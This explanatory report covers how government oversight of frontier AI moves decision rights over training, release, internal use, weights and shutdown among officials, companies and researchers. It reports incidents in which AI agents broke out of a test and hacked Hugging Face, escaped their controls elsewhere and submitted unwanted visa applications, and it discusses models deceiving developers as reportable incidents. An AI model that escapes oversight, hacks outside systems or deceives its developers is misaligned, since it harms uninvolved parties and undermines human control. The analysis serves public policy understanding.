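# How government oversight of frontier AI shifts influence among governments, companies and researchers

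## Who decides about frontier AI, and how governments become involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. For most of the field's short history, they also decided when to release a model, who could use it and for what. Governments now want to take part in those decisions. The newest models can find exploitable software flaws at scale, armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use them, and several of the companies' leaders say publicly that the technology could lead to catastrophe.

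It is still undecided how large a role governments will play. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI oversight, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Several bills in Congress propose measures ranging from federal safety standards to mandatory incident reports. The Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which of these ideas could become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

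### Six decisions about a model

Officials can gain a say over one thing an AI company does and none over another, so dividing control into decision rights is more useful than saying that a government does or doesn't "control" AI. A decision right is the power to settle one question about a model, and six of them matter here.

| Decision right | The question | Who held it before governments stepped in |
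| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Whether to build a model, when to start, how large to make it | The company's leaders |
| Internal use | What staff may do with a model that the public doesn't have | The company's leaders, mostly out of outsiders' sight |
| Release | Who gets access, and when | The company's leaders |
| Terms of use | What customers may do with the model | The company, through its contracts |
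| Custody of the weights | Who stores and guards the numbers that make up the trained model | The company, often on machines it rents from a cloud provider |
| Shutdown | Who can withdraw a model or switch it off | The company, and in practice any cloud provider that runs the model |

Companies held these rights because they owned the models and few laws restricted them. They still exercise these rights on their own. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier before staff may use that model for research on its successors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes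 these decisions about training, release and internal use. No official ordered them, so Anthropic can reverse them.

Internal use is the hardest of the six for an outsider to follow. Customers, journalists and rivals can try a model and complain about it only once it is on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, found "no governance of internal deployment", though it added that some existing legal frameworks might cover the practice on certain readings. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) came to much the same view, finding that governments generally can't see what companies do with their models in-house and learn about it only when a company chooses to disclose it. One of the most valuable uses of a strong model is helping to build a stronger one, so a government that monitors only releases may be examining models that the company has already surpassed internally.

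Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, choose its users and ignore the developer's terms, and the developer can't switch that copy off. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. Anthropic shares the concern about security, and gave better protection of its weights as one of the main reasons for its training delay.

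### Who has influence, and where it comes from

Governments influence frontier AI through law, money and coercion. Besides awarding contracts, officials affect developers' access to chips, electricity, building permits and foreign markets. A government is also several bodies with different aims. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues export controls, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are customers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, and the states pass their own laws. Congress hasn't settled whether federal law should override those state laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum requirements that states may exceed.

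Company leaders draw influence from ownership, infrastructure and knowing more about their models than anyone else does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, frontier companies hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses, which makes the companies hard for any state to do without. Competition weakens their position, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

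Researchers can influence the six decisions through their knowledge, a reputation that lends weight to their warnings, and the option to leave, though they have no legal claim to any of the decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an unusually concrete example of the last of these. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an interested party's account of his own company's recruiting, and it includes no figures, but the mechanism makes sense wherever skilled people are scarce.

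Researchers outside the companies also have trouble getting access. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, was able to review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff because the company had invited it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many developers train and serve their models, so they see much of what happens there and could in principle refuse service. In the Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Triolo (2026) calls them possible "quasi-regulators". His evidence is a single case in which, according to public reporting, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a way around an Anthropic model's safeguards, and the government then restricted that model.

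### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information.

If a law forbids the sale of any frontier model without a minister's signature, the minister has formal authority over release. But if her only evidence is a test report written by the company, and her staff can't repeat the tests, she will probably approve most models, and the company will in effect still decide what is released.

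Governments can also have more influence than their formal powers give them. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can give the government access to frontier models before release, but it did not require a licence. Triolo cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation around big launches, and he thinks this already looks like an informal review. A developer that hopes for government contracts and grid connections has good reason to comply with such expectations.

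### The steps of state involvement

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that the US government would gradually increase its control over frontier AI developers while leaving them in private hands. They called this soft nationalization, and said they were predicting it, not recommending it. They argued that full nationalization, the transfer of a company or its models into state ownership, was the wrong thing to watch for. Some writers expected the government to gather all frontier development into one project, as it had done with the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought that unlikely because the industry had over $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and much of it was tied into the ordinary business of some of the world's largest corporations. They also thought it unnecessary, since the government could get what it wanted by less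 drastic means.

They sketched thirteen sets of policy levers, most of them running from light to heavy. A government might first ask for reports on large training runs, then require approval in advance, and in the extreme ban them. It might move from requiring reports of misuse to licensing particular applications. It might also require that a federal agency be able to shut down a running system. Governments could combine the levers freely, using heavy ones for one decision right and leaving the rest alone.

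A reader commenting on the post objected that most industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls that nationalization. The reply accepted this for the lighter measures, and the objection seems right. An incident report gives officials information without letting them make decisions for the company.

Triolo expects government involvement to deepen in stages. The first is visibility, through mandatory reports, evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain access to training runs, hold back certain deployments, restrict the release of weights or limit a model to trusted users. The third is operational integration, meaning classified development work, developers that depend on defence contracts, priority access to chips and power, and secure facilities for selected models. The last is ownership,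 which he expects only if the earlier stages disappoint the government or a crisis intervenes.

It is safer to read Triolo's steps as a ranking by intrusiveness than as a timetable, because the United States has not taken them in order. Visibility dates from 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. By mid-2026, Anthropic engineers were already working inside the National Security Agency, which counts as integration, while most testing by CAISI was still voluntary. Ownership also came up early. Deutscher (2026) reported on the idea in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, and the administration already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization normally starts with equity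 stakes, subsidies, dependence on state contracts and export controls.

### How control can move while ownership stays put

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model at finding software flaws, and Fable 5 was the version for the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export control powers of this kind. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government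 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic's ownership did not change during those eighteen days, and the government appointed nobody to its board. The company still held the weights and could go on training. It lost control over release and, in effect, over shutdown, because export law happened to give officials power over those decisions. Cheng had argued more generally, in a comment on the 2024 post, that owning frontier AI and controlling it are different things, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Buying Anthropic would have raised questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law, and would have made officials responsible for many decisions they had shown no interest in making.

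### What pushes governments further

Triolo names four triggers that could move Washington to operational integration or beyond.

- **A capability threshold.** A model crosses a widely recognized line, for instance in discovering unknown software flaws or in making pathogens easier to engineer. The effect is stronger if the developer itself says that general release would be unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or can't evaluate it independently.
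- **Military dependence.** Frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, and the state demands assured access and the right to override the vendor.
- **Geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, say, or a rival turns out to have paired frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

He counts Mythos as an early case of the threshold trigger because Anthropic at first withheld it from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. The NSA's reported use of the model points toward military dependence. Loss of visibility is an awkward trigger because officials would first have to find out what they had missed, which the secrecy around internal use makes harder.

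These are one analyst's expectations from the summer of 2026, and all four concern national security. They fit the executive branch better than Congress, where much of the pressure has come from voters. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. The president dislikes the idea of a binding law, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Until Congress has those votes, orders like the one of 12 June remain the faster route.

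### Five views on who should decide

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues for leaving the decisions with companies and says today's calls for state control repeat an argument made during every earlier technological revolution. Amodei wants a public authority with binding power. In June he asked for mandatory tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and by November he was asking for rules that block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Others want private verifiers to do the checking under government supervision. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute holds a similar position and supports compulsory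 audits for every frontier developer. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalizing the developers if investors abandon them. Some people worry most about what the state itself might do with AI, and want independent bodies to check whatever power it gains.

They disagree about whether officials or developers are better at judging a release, and whether a company may refuse to let its own government use its AI for a particular purpose. They also disagree about how useful a legal power is to a regulator who lacks the knowledge to apply it, whether private auditors can stay honest, and how much influence researchers and firms keep once the state takes the lead.

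## The view that companies should keep the decisions

Developers still make most of the decisions about frontier AI, and the Trump administration would mostly leave it that way. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi described US policy as keeping the country's dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" and set up a team of lawyers to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The administration has made exceptions for national security, most visibly in its June order against Anthropic's two models. Like the administration, free-market writers such as Thierer think companies should decide by default.

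### The case for company control

Supporters of this view argue first that developers know their models better than officials do. A developer's staff spend months training and testing a model before anyone else uses it. They learn which safeguards hold under pressure and which fail, and officials mostly learn this from them. An official who blocks a release on second-hand evidence may keep a useful tool from people who need it, such as engineers who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

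Rules also go out of date quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, pointed to near-weekly model releases from the big developers while making a point about healthy competition. The same pace makes regulations hard to draft, because a test that suits this spring's models may be useless by the time it takes effect. Even critics of voluntary promises see some advantages in them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such promises let companies try different methods and aim at something other than minimizing their legal risk.

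Another worry is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford a compliance department and a start-up often can't, so a costly rule may benefit the large developer. In September Amodei called for slower AI development and a narrow waiver from competition law so that rivals could talk about safety. Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion and named no company, replied that firms seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who saw the proposal as another attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the regulatory landscape". The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's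 AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson calls the danger a "moat".

Finally, supporters of this view say that courts and agencies can already punish harm. Ferguson dislikes talk of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that "break loose" with desires of their own. He regards agents as tools, and suggested in late September that the developers who instruct them would be liable for damage the agents cause. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he adds that the FTC's existing power over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers.

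Developers' knowledge of their models is an incomplete argument for leaving decisions to companies, because the people who know most about a model are often not the people who decide what happens to it. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story broke midway through a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the report is right, OpenAI had the relevant knowledge and its leaders didn't act on it. That wouldn't show that officials are better judges, but it would weaken the claim that developers will make the best decisions because they know the most.

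### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

That same day, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The Accord is the fullest expression so far of the view that companies should police themselves. The signatories promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

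1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
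4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with any problems.

No regulator enforces the pact, which Trump called "morally binding" while praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the government appoints no common auditor and the text specifies no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Each company chooses its own auditor, which raises questions about the auditor's incentives.

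The signatories and officials disagree about how much the Accord settles. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that big technology companies' attempts to regulate themselves "have been a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

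The Accord is also in tension with the worry about moats. Gomez objected to Amodei's waiver, arguing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules, yet six very large companies are now meeting to write standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and says plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A voluntary standard can't keep a newcomer out of the market by itself, but it could later do so if Congress copied it into law or large customers began to insist on it.

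The promises had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The White House statement reported by CNA (2026) lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI. According to the statement, the companies agreed to the following timetable.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
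| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Auditors may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against, which is a little odd. The wording on the board committee is softer than the rest, and the committee will review its own company's compliance. A company that misses one of these dates would break a public promise but would not be breaking the law.

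### Which decisions the Accord moves

None of the six decision rights passes to the government. A developer must monitor a model during training, but nobody outside the company can forbid or limit the training run. The company can release a model without the auditor's approval. The four layers don't cover terms of use or who guards the weights. A duty to fix problems might sometimes lead a company to withdraw a model, but the company would still make that decision.

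The Accord could matter most for internal use, because the controls apply before a model reaches the public. To check them properly, an auditor would need to see some of what the company does with its unreleased models, and few outsiders have had such access. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and under the four layers officials and the public receive nothing.

Any shift in influence would therefore happen inside the company. Directors generally have formal authority over executives but depend on them for information. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team and an outside auditor has a better chance of using its authority. How much this helps depends on whether the directors are willing, and in practice able, to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model. At OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings, such a committee might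 have made a difference, or it might have heard the same warnings and agreed with the executives.

### Enforcement without new law

The FTC is the main test of the claim that existing law is enough. Ferguson opened an investigation of AI developers before July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unnamed source in CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* gave this timing and said the agency would demand information and executives' testimony. The demands would also go to METR, so outside researchers may have to answer to investigators along with the developers they study.

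In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios reporting that the agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

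The interest in marketing fits Ferguson's approach. He said in August that the FTC's AI cases concentrate on companies whose advertising promises more than their products deliver. That focus might give the Accord some legal weight, since a signatory that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be making a false claim, but nobody has tested that idea in court. The approach is less useful against a developer that is candid about danger. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would be hard to call misleading advertising. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which might let it do more.

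A more basic limit of existing law is that it mostly works after the damage is done. For ordinary harms, the prospect of a lawsuit often makes companies careful beforehand, as defenders of existing law can point out. The threat is weaker where the damage would exceed anything the company could pay, or where nobody could undo it. It also depends on someone finding out, since a prosecutor can't bring a case about a breach that only the developer knows of. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms disclosed, often weeks or months late, further incidents in which agents had escaped their controls. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the firms disclosed some of these only after independent researchers had discovered them.

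### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has so far responded to this with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, five days after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. The vice chairs are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), published in Fortune.

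The Force has 120 days to produce a report. The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. However, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the members met to adopt their charter, which would make the deadline about 12 February. At that meeting, the members also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses); and control of models and accountability for them.

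According to Hindustan Times, which cites media reports, the charter covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Under it, the members will examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

Clayton seems to favour some requirement of this kind. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and to stop it happening again. He cited no statute, but Anthropic would probably comply without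 one, because it is under FTC investigation and the government has already ordered two of its models shut off.

Clayton also takes a broader view of liability than Ferguson, for whom it depends on who instructed the tool, in some cases a customer. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force has not yet settled this difference, which could matter a great deal once millions of customers are giving agents their own instructions.

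Companies could keep control even if they had to report incidents, but requiring the reports would still be an admission that voluntary disclosure hasn't worked well enough. On 12 November Michael briefed the Force on progress towards national standards for such reports, but the Force can only make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by the authority of Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

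### How earlier promises fared

The US government has tried voluntary commitments before. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do. All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI took part.

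Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described; press reports and leaks didn't count.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and each scored at least 60%. The average for weight security was much lower, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

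These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its weights. Some of the companies largely don't develop models, so the commitment on weights barely applied to them. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that the weights were unprotected, and better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell, since the White House had created no way to monitor the promises. The high scores are ambiguous too, because the large developers might have done much of this work anyway.

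Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 version, at least since December, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is hardly better on verification, since an outsider may learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditor found.

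A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching stronger safeguards to more capable models, was for years the best-known example of a developer binding itself. It included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

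The companies reply that restraint by one developer only gives the lead to its rivals, who may be less careful. This is plausible, since American developers are a few months apart. A company that paused for half a year could lose its position while someone else built much the same models. But Anthropic postponed a training run in November without waiting for anyone else, so some restraint is evidently feasible.

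The reply also raises a problem for the view it is meant to defend. If each company would be more careful provided the others were too, then letting each decide separately produces less caution than the companies say they want. They could try to solve this by agreement, but the four layers of their Accord contain no commitment about pace or when to stop, and a private pact to slow down is what the antitrust plaintiffs are suing over. Amodei concludes that the government has to supply the common rule.

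## The view that a public regulator should hold binding power

Many others share Amodei's wish for a common rule. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold this view want a public body that can legally demand information from developers and, if necessary, stop them.

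### The case for a public authority

The main moral argument is that frontier AI can harm people who never consented to the risk, and governments at least have to answer to those people at elections. A company's customers accept its terms of use, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any terms when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The victims of an engineered pathogen would not have agreed to the release of the model that helped to make it either. A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm if it goes badly, so even a well-informed developer has reason to take more risk than the people exposed to it would choose.

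The common rule that Amodei wants would also restrain a careful company's rivals, but only those within the law's jurisdiction, which for an American statute would exclude a developer in China.

Finally, an outside researcher can publish a warning and an auditor can resign, but only the state can make a company hand over its records or switch off a model. The US government already has some of this power and has used it awkwardly. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that officials have been relying on legal powers never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the affected company, and that Congress should legislate soon to fix this. The June order against Anthropic's two models, for example, rested on export law. On this argument, a statute would protect developers as well as the public.

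The idea took its modern form in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that copies spread easily. They thought self-regulation probably wouldn't be enough, so they proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Most proposals now before Congress are variations on that list, usually without licensing.

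### What OpenAI asked for, and what it would gain

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The company argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, and that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Under the plan, developers would have to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased weights, hire an auditor every year and report serious incidents. Once CAISI had the staff and skill, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before release. In September, OpenAI again called for mandatory national rules.

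Under OpenAI's plan, officials at CAISI would gain information about model releases but could not block them. CAISI would evaluate the model and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings along with its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wrote that no single lab should determine the pace of AI development, but the powers it proposed for CAISI don't include slowing any developer down.

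A company can gain a good deal by requesting such regulation. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, which would leave it with one set of rules instead of several. Its rivals would have to take on costs that it already bears in part, since it publishes a safety framework and voluntarily shares models with CAISI. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, which favours companies already in the queue for one. OpenAI also asks for legal certainty when developers work together on safety, which is valuable to a company that faces, or may face, antitrust suits.

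None of this proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since a rule can be good even if it suits a company. OpenAI accepted compulsory evaluation and opposed blanket protection from liability. But the details still deserve suspicion. OpenAI asked for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because that attack began inside a test.

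### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July, and it was referred to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's record of the bill's progress, *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors' copy is stamped 22 July and still has a blank for the bill number. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mistakenly gives June, probably by confusion with the Great American AI Act, a larger discussion draft that the pair released on 4 June.

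The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise this threshold but not lower it. This is strange because the official must also take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. A dangerous model trained just below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress acted.

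A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development.

| Clause | Who must comply | Effect on decision rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report published at or before release | Every frontier developer | None; the public learns more about the release |
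| Registration | Large developers | A condition on training, release and internal use, but no official approves them |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | Large developers | The company decides on release and internal use under its own published rules, above a federal minimum; it must also explain how it guards its weights |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | None directly; the verifier can alert the Secretary of Commerce |
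| Incident report within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | None; officials learn of failures |
| Emergency order | Any frontier developer | The Secretary can take over training, release, internal use and shutdown for a time, and can restrict particular uses |

A large developer may not train, release or run a frontier model without registering, which means filing its name, addresses, main owners and contacts and paying a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting a filing, so registration is not a licence. The penalty for ignoring the rule is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

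The safety framework is more binding, because a large developer must publish how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and then follow what it published. It can loosen the framework later if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pledge to pause, provided the weaker framework met the federal minimum.

The bill provides for two outside checks. The yearly audit determines whether a developer followed its framework. For very large developers, a government-licensed verifier also judges, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough, including for risks from internal use. "Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard fits poorly with the argument from consent, because the benefits may go to a model's users while the risk falls on everyone else.

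The bill requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such a deadline would have made a difference to OpenAI's late disclosures. The bill doesn't define "loss of control". Agents that break out of a test and hack another company surely qualify, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's agents, which submitted incomplete visa applications, do.

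### How the emergency order would work

Only the order lets an official stop a developer. Before issuing it, the Secretary of Commerce must conclude, at least provisionally, that training, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition requires a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving the model. A careless release that doesn't pose this level of risk wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

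The Secretary then issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or without notice if there is no time. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing and also makes the ruling. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

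Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks, more than twice as long as the June order against Anthropic lasted, without having to defend itself in court on non-constitutional grounds. If a provisional order lapsed without a final one, courts might never review it on those grounds.

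The same section would also take power away from the government, because it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It probably would not have prevented the June order, since an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreigners, and continue to use export law.

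### The contest with the states

States have passed AI laws while Congress has been debating the issue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315. The technology industry wants federal law to override, or preempt, such state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

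Congress rejected the broadest version in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which led to Bondi's team for challenging state laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He seems to be right about the formal authority, since an order can start lawsuits and withhold money, but a court or a legislature has to overturn the laws.

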